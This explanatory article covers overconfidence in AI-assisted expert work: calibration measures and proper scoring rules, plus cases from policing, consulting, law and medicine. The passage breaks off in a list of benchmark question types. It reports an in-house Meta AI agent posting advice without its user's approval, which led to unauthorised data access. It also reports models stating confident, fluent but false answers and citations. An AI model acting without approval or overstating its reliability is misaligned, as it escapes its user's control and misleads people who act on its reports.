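# Overconfidence in AI-assisted expert work, and how organisations can make it acceptable to say "I don't know"

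## What do overconfidence and admitting ignorance mean, and how are they measured?

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. When people answer professional questions with the help of AI, both the software that drafts the answer and the person who passes it on can be overconfident. Psychologists have measured overconfidence in people since at least the 1970s. Computer scientists now use much the same calculations to measure it in language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The opposite behaviour, declining to answer because one does not know enough, is called abstention.

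A case from English policing shows how doubt about an AI's output can be lost before a decision is made. In October 2025 West Midlands Police was advising a local safety group on whether supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match in Birmingham. One of its reports said the club's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reports in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee said the sentence came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and was "an AI hallucination". Hallucination is the usual word for a false statement that a model presents as fact.

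Someone could have caught the error at three points. The false sentence named a competition, a stage and a date, and nothing in its wording marked it as a guess. Whoever ran the search apparently saw no need to check a fixture list. The force was also not looking for reasons to hesitate. Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that confirmation bias had shaped its case for keeping the fans out. The chief constable then twice told a committee of MPs that the match had not come from AI, and had to correct himself in writing.

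The invented match appeared in a report for a meeting on 24 October, eight days after the safety group made its decision, so it did not cause the ban. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) also traces some of the questionable claims in a police letter of 10 October to an AI search, and that letter came before the decision.

Workers commonly report passing off a chatbot's answers as their own. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% said they had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% said they had presented its output as their own. A column in The Irish Times describes a business-school student who typed the professor's questions into ChatGPT during lectures and read out the replies as if they were his own.

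### Why fluent text carries no sign of its reliability

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further towards answers that people rate as good. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. The result is usually grammatical and often right, but the same process produces true and false sentences, so both read equally smoothly. A person who half-remembers a court ruling tends to be vague about the name or the year, whereas a model can state the wrong name and year fluently.

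The probabilities inside the model are of some help, but limited. They measure how likely a wording is, so a true claim can get a low probability because it can be worded in many ways, and a wrong date can get a high one because it fits easily into a familiar sentence. Users of commercial models often cannot see these probabilities, and *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on human ratings distorts them. Researchers therefore often prompt the model to give, along with its answer, the probability that the answer is right, which is called its stated confidence. *Confidence Bench* notes that this number may partly reflect the phrasing of the prompt or a habit of following instructions.

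Overreliance means following AI output when it is wrong and the user could have rejected or checked it. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. In the police case, the inspector diagnosed confirmation bias instead. An officer with this bias may accept a false statement because it suits their conclusion, and would have accepted it from a newspaper too.

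### What overconfidence is not

Ignorance is a lack of knowledge, and it does not in itself harm calibration. Someone who knows nothing about Dutch contract law and says so is not overconfident. Lying means asserting what one believes to be false, whereas an overconfident person believes what she says, but more firmly than her record justifies. The Home Affairs Committee made this distinction when it judged the chief constable, who had given wrong information on two occasions. It criticised his "lack of professional curiosity" but concluded that he had not intentionally misled anyone, since nobody had told him about Copilot.

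Hiding the source of an answer is a separate matter. Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, explained in a letter that a law-school intern in chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research in June 2025 without telling anyone, although chambers policy and the law school both forbade it. Staff then published the draft opinion by mistake, before the usual review. According to Senator Grassley's summary of their complaint, the defendants' lawyers said that the draft contained quotations that appear in none of the cited decisions, and that it described motions to dismiss as denied when the courts had granted them. We cannot tell from the concealment whether the intern believed the quotations.

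Surveys easily blur these distinctions. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers a poll of 2,037 working American adults for WalkMe, which sells AI adoption software. The share who admitted feigning knowledge of AI at a meeting fell from 45.2% in 2025 to 28.3% a year later, and the share who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5%. Meanwhile, 90% said they felt confident using AI, though only 24.6% said it works on the first try. Lichtenberg reads this as a shift from bluffing to overconfidence. That may be right, but the poll cannot show it, because measuring overconfidence requires comparing confidence with accuracy, and nobody tested the quality of the respondents' work.

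Lying is harder to distinguish from error in language models, because researchers disagree about whether a model believes anything. The measures below don't require an answer to that question, because they compare a stated number with an outcome.

### Three forms of overconfidence

The psychological literature long used one word for several things. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted it into three:

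- **Overestimation** is thinking one did better than one did. A student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right and got three.
- **Overplacement** is wrongly thinking oneself better than others. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure that a belief is accurate. Researchers ask for the length of the Nile and a range that the respondent is 90% sure contains it. Such ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

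By their count, roughly 64% of the empirical studies examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. The distinction matters because people can show one form without another. On difficult tasks, people overestimate their own score yet believe they did worse than others. So a finding that accountants rate themselves above their colleagues at using AI would be little evidence that they trust a particular answer too much.

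The usual test, however, does not separate all three. Respondents answer a question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then estimate the probability that their answer is right. Moore and Healy point out that being too sure of a single answer is both overestimation and overprecision. Most tests of language models have this form and share the ambiguity. This does little harm to someone deciding whether to act on an answer, because she needs to know how often answers given with that much confidence are right.

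### Calibration, and a worked example

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, take their measure of overconfidence from psychology:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right

A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The weakness of this measure is that opposite errors cancel. Expected calibration error avoids that. It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin while ignoring its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

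expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score skips the bins and works answer by answer. With *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), it is the average squared difference, so lower is better:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Suppose an analyst gives ten answers, each at 90% confidence, and six are right. Her overconfidence is 90 − 60 = 30 points. Her Brier score is the average of the squared errors, which are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each right answer and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each wrong one. These add up to 3.30, so her score is 0.33. If she had given the same ten answers at 60% confidence, the squared errors would have been 0.16 and 0.36, for a score of 0.24 and no calibration error. The table adds two other ways of rating the same ten answers.

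| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten at 90% | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| All ten at 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Five at 80% (four right), five at 40% (two right) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Five at 100% (three right), five at 20% (three right) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The analyst who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't help the reader tell which four answers are wrong. The analyst who splits her answers between 80% and 40% is just as well calibrated and more informative, but only the Brier score shows the difference. The last row shows the cancelling problem, where measured overconfidence is zero because average confidence equals accuracy, even though the individual ratings are badly off.

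That row also shows how much expected calibration error depends on the choice of bins. With all ten answers in a single bin, the error falls from 0.40 to zero. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins and warn that results are sensitive to this choice, while Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. Small differences between studies on this measure probably mean little.

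Brier scores can also mislead, because they depend on the questions. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and states 25% confidence each time can expect a score of 0.1875, which is better than every score in the table, even though the guesser knows nothing. Scores can be compared only on the same set of questions. They should also be reported with accuracy, because a respondent who cared only about her Brier score could give answers she knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence in them, and get a perfect score of zero.

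Sample size also matters, because ten answers can expose gross overconfidence but not moderate overconfidence. A person who is right 90% of the time when she says she is 90% sure would still get eight or fewer out of ten right about a quarter of the time. She would get six or fewer right only about once in eighty tries.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

In an example from the statistician Tilmann Gneiting, a company pays someone for forecasts and expects his best assessment. He will give it only if doing so gives him the lowest expected penalty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule with that property as proper, and as strictly proper if no other report does equally well. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed such rules into a principled way of judging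 probability forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

A little algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. Say a forecaster believes that her answer has probability *q* of being right, and reports *p*. Her expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

She cannot change the last term, which reflects how uncertain she is. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when she reports what she believes. Someone who believes 60% and says 90% incurs a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, which is the difference between 0.33 and 0.24 in the example.

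Some scoring rules that look sensible reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and the outcome, without the square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.48 if she honestly said 60%, but only 0.40 if she claimed certainty.

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only for people who care about their score, and someone whose promotion depends on sounding sure has other incentives. The rule also doesn't give people better insight into what they know. A forecaster who sincerely believes she is 90% likely to be right, but is right 60% of the time, will keep saying 90% at least until she sees her results.

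### Abstention and what it costs

Measuring abstention takes two figures, the share of questions answered and the accuracy of those answers, because a person or system that declines every question makes no errors but is also no use. If the analyst who rated five answers at 80% and five at 40% declines the doubtful five, her errors fall from four to one, but she also withholds two correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does compared with a missing answer, and this comparison sets the confidence level below which declining is better. Her colleague, who rates every answer at 60%, has no basis for choosing which questions to decline.

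Test designers have to decide how to score a refusal. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count each one as a random guess at 25% confidence on their four-option questions, because leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are. They also found that a refusal is not always an admission of ignorance. Most refusals came on questions asking for a particular word from a well-known book, and the majority of those refusals were about copyright. Some models hardly ever refused and instead stated a low probability, giving the user a tentative answer and a warning.

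People can also take that middle course, and can be more exact about what they don't know. The columnist in The Irish Times recalls a Cambridge admissions interview in which a professor asked whether the nation-state was in decline. She replied that she was not sure what a nation-state was. The professor helped her work out the term with a few simple questions, and then they returned to his original one.

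## Why is confident reliance on AI answers dangerous in real work?

A wrong answer from a language model does harm only when somebody acts on it or passes it on. In professional work, the person who asked the question, the person who reviews the draft and the person who signs it usually each have a chance to stop it first. Recent cases from consulting, engineering and law help explain how errors get past all of them.

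### Errors that look like good work

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Its footnotes cited a 2021 book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney. The book does not exist, although the publisher is real and one footnote gave page numbers. According to a journalist's enquiry that the department later released, Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles. Another footnote gave the correct author, journal, year and issue for an article, but the wrong title.

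Such errors are hard to see because models reproduce the form of a citation well. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court rulings on AI errors, said in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations always follow one format. No lawyer knows every past case, he said, so the only way to check whether a case exists is to look it up.

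Deloitte says these errors came from using AI to edit, not to do research. In a letter of 2 September 2025, which Australia's Department of Finance later released, the firm said its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool to complete draft citations, format them to a style guide, and shorten a summary of a court case. It said the team had supplied the full source list. Tidying footnotes sounds like one of the safest tasks to give a model, so people may check the results less carefully.

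The letter also said that everyone on the team had been trained, including on the importance of reviewing output against the sources, and that reviewers had corrected some errors and missed others. Six weeks later the firm's Australian chief executive apologised in a letter accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two accounts leave it unclear whether a proper review failed or whether nobody did one.

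### Asking because one cannot judge

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, knew at once that something was wrong with the Crawford book because he had never heard of it and its title was outside Crawford's field (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Whoever formatted the footnotes at Deloitte presumably lacked that knowledge. Many people who consult a model are in the same position. They ask because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to notice when it is wrong.

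Something similar happened at Meta in March 2026. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an in-house AI agent (a program that can take actions as well as write answers) to analyse it. The agent posted its reply without the colleague's approval, and an engineer followed the advice, which was wrong. Employees then had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), or over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It confirmed the incident to The Information, which had obtained internal documents about it, but denied that anyone had mishandled user data.

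The agent's unapproved post was a separate fault, but it exposed nothing until a person acted on the advice. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the employee knew from a footer that a bot had written the reply, and that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks. This is true, but an engineer who knew better would have needed the advice less. The footer did not help anyone judge whether the advice was right.

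People may also misjudge how well they check AI answers. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed participants over three waves, found that their confidence in their ability to check AI output exceeded their actual performance. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, users defer to an algorithm more readily when its output is harder to verify independently. If that holds generally, people rely on AI most when they are least able to catch its mistakes.

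### The same mistake, many times over

A popular AI model can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people in different firms, whereas a consultant who misunderstands a rule misleads only her own clients. None of those people will discover the error by checking with another user of the same model.

Asking a second model helps less than one might hope, because different models can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The researchers measured error as the model's stated probability minus the outcome. The errors of any two models correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training on human ratings as possible causes.

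These figures probably overstate the problem. When an event surprises everyone, all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction, so even forecasters with nothing in common would make somewhat correlated errors. The researchers also suspect that some of the outcomes were already in the models' training data. Forecasts also differ from citations, because two models may well invent different court cases, and comparing their answers would then expose the invention.

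Lawyers who left the checking to AI have filed invented cases and quotations in court. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer in a New York trademark case who put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. In Louisiana, a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, and the judge then found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, opposing counsel and the court questioned several decisions that nobody could find, and the lawyers submitted copies of them. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that ChatGPT had also written the copies.

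Specialised products reduce the risk but don't remove it. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer versions may do better, but in *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeal decided in April 2026, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw.

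### What a signature adds

When an AI error gets into a published report or a court filing, readers trust it as the work of a consultancy or a law firm. The Australian department had commissioned Deloitte because it wanted independent expert advice. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, complained in September 2025 that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never told the department that AI caused them. She demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. The department later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000 on a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

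Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings, whereas Rishniw wrote that they risked undermining "the substance and credibility" of the analysis. Both could be right. An analysis of computer code does not depend on a footnote about the rule of law, but most readers cannot repeat the analysis. They judge it partly by the parts of the report they can check, and some of those were invented.

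Having several people sign a document does not catch AI errors if none of them has checked it. A federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 over briefs full of AI errors, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*. One had used ChatGPT, and the other three had signed the documents without checking them. Two federal judges made the same mistake, issuing error-riddled rulings on the same day in 2025. One was Neals, whose intern's research ended up in a published opinion.

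Charlotin's database is the fullest count of such errors in court. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 came from the United States. That is an increase of about five cases a day, though some of the additions may be older rulings. The October figures come from Vaquill, which sells legal data and has an interest in lawyers worrying about citations, but it took them from the public database. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. More entries involve people representing themselves (885) than lawyers (587).

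An entry in the database does not always mean a punishment. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction. In the 158 that record a sum of money, the median is $3,000. But the worst outcomes are severe:

- In the New York trademark case, Judge Failla entered a default judgment in February 2026, so the client lost the case because of the lawyer's filings. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.
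- In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, penalties and fees reached $110,204.38, the largest sum in the database for a case involving a US lawyer.
- A federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations in a lawsuit about a fireworks show in Tennessee.
- In June 2026 another appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.
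- A federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience resigned in March 2026 after filing a brief with invented quotations, as National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* reports.

Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been open about the error. A federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 wrote that it would probably have fined her less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Nebraska's supreme court referred a lawyer for discipline after he denied using AI and blamed a computer fault, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

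### How a better model can let more errors through

Charlotin told KIOS that the trouble arises because AI is "just too good" without being perfect. Nobody would file a tool's output unread if it were wrong half the time. A tool becomes dangerous when it is right often enough that people stop checking it, and simple arithmetic shows how the loss of checking can cancel out an improvement in the model.

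Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and its users check 90% of its answers. If every check catches the error, 10% × 10% = 1% of all answers are errors that reach the client. A better model is wrong only 4% of the time, but its users trust it more and check only 25% of its answers, so the figure rises to 4% × 75% = 3%. The better model makes fewer than half as many mistakes, yet three times as many reach the client. Its users would have to check 75% of its answers to get back to 1%.

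The result depends heavily on the assumption that checks catch every error. If a check catches an error only with probability *d*, the calculation becomes

errors that slip through = share wrong × (1 − share checked × *d*)

| Share of errors that a check catches | Older model (10% wrong, 90% checked) | Better model (4% wrong, 25% checked) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 75% | 3.25% | 3.25% |
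| 50% | 5.5% | 3.5% |

If checks catch three in four errors, equally many errors slip through with either model. With worse checks, the better model is safer even though people hardly check it, because heavy checking then achieves less. So the paradox is mainly a risk for organisations with good checks. The calculation also assumes that people choose at random which answers to check. Fewer errors will slip through if people can pick out the doubtful answers, but a fluent error shows few signs of being wrong.

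Checking less is sometimes reasonable. In the example with perfect checks, users of the better model do 65 fewer checks per hundred answers and let through two more errors, or one extra error for every 32 or 33 checks skipped. That trade-off is good for someone drafting internal emails but terrible for a lawyer, who can look up a citation in a few minutes and may lose the case if she doesn't.

The percentages in the example are invented, but there is evidence that people check a tool less when it works well. The US health-research agency AHRQ notes in a brief on diagnostic safety that people tend to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones, so clinicians may become less vigilant if AI rarely errs. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes older experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which operators with a very reliable but imperfect automated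 aid performed worse than those without one.

Surveys are a poor guide to how often workers check AI answers. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), an online survey, found that people hold AI to different standards of accuracy at work and in their personal lives. It did not establish why, and it proposes interviews to find out when users check more. Even honest answers reveal little about how well people check, because participants in the verification study greatly overrated their own checking. Surveys funded by software sellers are weaker still, because the seller usually benefits from a particular result.

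### Do training and expertise protect?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the best direct test, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 participants were physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, alongside the usual references.

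Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
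| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The loss in the three cases with errors was probably larger than these averages. If the scores cover all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician, a journal digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

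So a 20-hour course did not make these physicians immune to flawed advice. But the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group working without AI, so we don't know whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. The sample was small, and half the cases contained a planted error, far more than a doctor would tolerate from a tool in daily use. It is hard to say which way this biases the result, though people might be more suspicious when errors are frequent than when they are rare.

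A later trial suggests that trained physicians can do better with help at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. Those who saw cues about the likely accuracy of the advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice.

Expertise in the subject seems to offer only partial protection against wrong AI answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions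 and kept the first ten correct to build trust, so the drop may be a different size with a real product.

The court cases are consistent with this. The prosecutor who resigned had thirty years' experience, and a South Carolina lawyer who took non-existent cases from Microsoft Copilot had forty. Long experience helps a lawyer notice an odd argument, but she can't know from experience whether an unfamiliar case with a plausible name exists.

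### Good advice that people ignore, and errors that nobody counts

Professionals can also rely on AI too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether a language model improved physicians' diagnoses when nobody had tampered with its advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the 50 physicians as a mix of senior doctors and residents. Those with access to the model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the group with conventional resources. The physicians with access to it missed most of that possible gain and would probably have done better had they relied on it more, although the test used written cases, which suit a model better than real patients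 do.

Later evidence on working with AI is more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a subsequent randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors also receive AI training. Training may therefore do more to help people use good advice than to protect them from bad advice.

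Outside medicine, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which confidence was low. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and made no significant difference on the 76 it got wrong, which is a net gain. But seeing the model's output directly led participants to adopt its wrong answers more often than not, so the benefit depends on how people receive the advice.

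Whether following AI advice helps on average depends on how much harm an error does. If 4% of answers are wrong, there are 24 right answers for every wrong one, so following them all without checking is worthwhile on average unless a wrong answer does more than 24 times as much harm as a right one does good. In many everyday tasks, a wrong answer does far less harm than that. In a court filing it often does more, because the model saves the lawyer about an hour and a fake citation can end the case. But Charlotin told AFP, the news agency behind the Straits Times article, that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

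Publicised failures can also make people rely on AI too little. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* describes what Dietvorst and colleagues called algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. A firm that bans AI after one embarrassing footnote avoids another, but it also loses the correct answers AI would have given, and nobody will report that loss as an incident.

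The incident counts don't show how common the danger is, because nobody knows how many court filings involve AI. The rise from 14 US lawyer cases in 2024 to 207 in 2025 could reflect wider use, more alert judges, worse checking or all of these. If AI use also rose about fifteenfold, the risk per filing involving AI did not change. The counts are also incomplete. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court or tribunal addressed the matter more than in passing, and he notes that the full number of fake citations must be larger.

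Vendor surveys don't fill the gap. ITPro's article on the Meta incident cites a SailPoint survey in which 39% of respondents said that AI agents had accessed unauthorised systems. That figure doesn't show how often this happened or how much harm it did, and SailPoint has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells software for controlling access to company systems. A court or a bar association could get better evidence by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained.

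## How overconfident are today's language models?

In May 2026, Michael and colleagues reported testing 11 language models on six sets of questions in English. On average, the models gave their favoured answer an 88% chance of being right, but 79% of those answers were right, so the models were overconfident by nine percentage points.

The researchers registered their plan before collecting the results, which made it harder to pick out favourable findings afterwards. For most questions, they asked the model to reason briefly, answer, and give an honest probability. The nine-point average combines question sets with very different results. The table shows simple averages over the 11 models, with the last column rounded after subtracting.

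| Question set | Task | Stated confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test | 84% | 59% | +25 points |
| HaluEval | Rating whether a supplied answer is true | 69% | 52% | +17 points |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 points |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 points |
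| SciQ | Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a college entrance test | 82% | 94% | −12 points |

The models were overconfident on logic puzzles and underconfident on reading questions. Four models each solved at least 95% of the puzzles and stated 94% confidence on average. The other seven solved only 37% on average but stated 78% confidence. Their accuracy was 59 points lower than the better group's, but their confidence was only 16 points lower. This comparison is based on 86 puzzles, because the researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form.

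### Why confidence lags behind difficulty

Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder and turns into underconfidence on easy ones. But logic puzzles differ from science trivia in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same.

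Each LifeEval question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. For a 25-year-old American man, it might guess 78 and put the chance of being within five years at 35%. Official US life tables give the true probability for any guess. Much of the uncertainty would remain however much the model knew, so even the best possible guesses would fall within the range only 56.8% of the time on average.

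When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the true probability of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. So the chance of being right rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

Michael and colleagues explain this by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy, one that rises and falls with accuracy, but by too little. Suppose a model gets 70% of all questions right, and its confidence moves only half as far from 70% as its accuracy does. Its confidence will be 55% on questions it gets right 40% of the time, which is 15 points too high, and 80% on questions it gets right 90% of the time, which is 10 points too low. Depending on the mix of questions, the model could look overconfident, underconfident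 or perfectly calibrated overall.

The nine-point figure therefore depends on the researchers' choice of questions as well as on the models. A test with more logic puzzles would have produced a bigger number. Users also can't correct a model's confidence by always subtracting nine points, because that would be too little on hard questions, and easy questions need an adjustment in the opposite direction.

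The models differed greatly in how much their confidence fell on harder questions. For each model, the researchers fitted a line relating overconfidence to question difficulty. A slope of 1 means roughly that the model's stated confidence stays the same however hard the question is, and a slope of 0 means that it falls in step with accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053, while Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged about 80%, and users could learn almost nothing from it about whether a particular guess was good.

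### Do reasoning models judge themselves better?

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, and the other six were ordinary chat models. On LifeEval, the average calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The chat models' confidence figures were also cruder, as 91% were multiples of five, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

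Memorisation may explain some of this advantage. The life tables are public, and a model that has memorised them can recall the probability without estimating its own uncertainty. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the tested models, search the written reasoning for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from GPT-o3.

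Among answers with no sign of memorisation, the gap shrinks a little, to 0.044 against 0.133. But that leaves only 35 to 45 questions for each of the three models that recalled the tables well. The other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, provide better evidence because they showed almost no strong signs of memorisation. Their errors on the remaining questions were 0.037 and 0.071, compared with 0.084 for the best chat model. So reasoning models are probably better calibrated on this task, though by less than in the headline comparison.

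The advantage of reasoning models varies across the other question sets. On the logic puzzles, their average calibration error was about 0.19, compared with 0.40 for chat models, but on science trivia the two groups hardly differed. The label "reasoning model" is also a poor guide to how well calibrated an individual product is. The two Claude Sonnet models were among the seven that did badly on the logic puzzles, with calibration errors of 0.39 and 0.33, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers classed as a chat model, was among the four that did well.

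Claude Sonnet 4 also had the largest error of any model on HaluEval. In this test, the prompt presents an answer supplied by the researchers as the model's own and asks for the probability that it is correct. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the answers 96% likely to be correct, and GPT-o3 rated them 54% likely. 52% of the answers were correct.

A model may state higher confidence in an answer when it is presented as the model's own. HaluEval can't show whether this happens, because no model rated the same answers labelled as somebody else's. This matters because the easiest way to check a chatbot's answer is to ask the same chatbot whether it is sure. That check is close to useless when a model states 96% confidence in a set of answers and half of them are false.

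All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the study is better evidence for the general pattern than for how any current product behaves.

### Newer models and unanswerable questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested somewhat newer models in July 2026 with ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote them by hand, and the team keeps them private so that developers cannot train on them. The paper counts 15 models, though three of these are GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning. Each answered the whole set three times.

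The questions come in four groups of 50:

- Spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- Calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer.
- Requests for a particular word from a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*.
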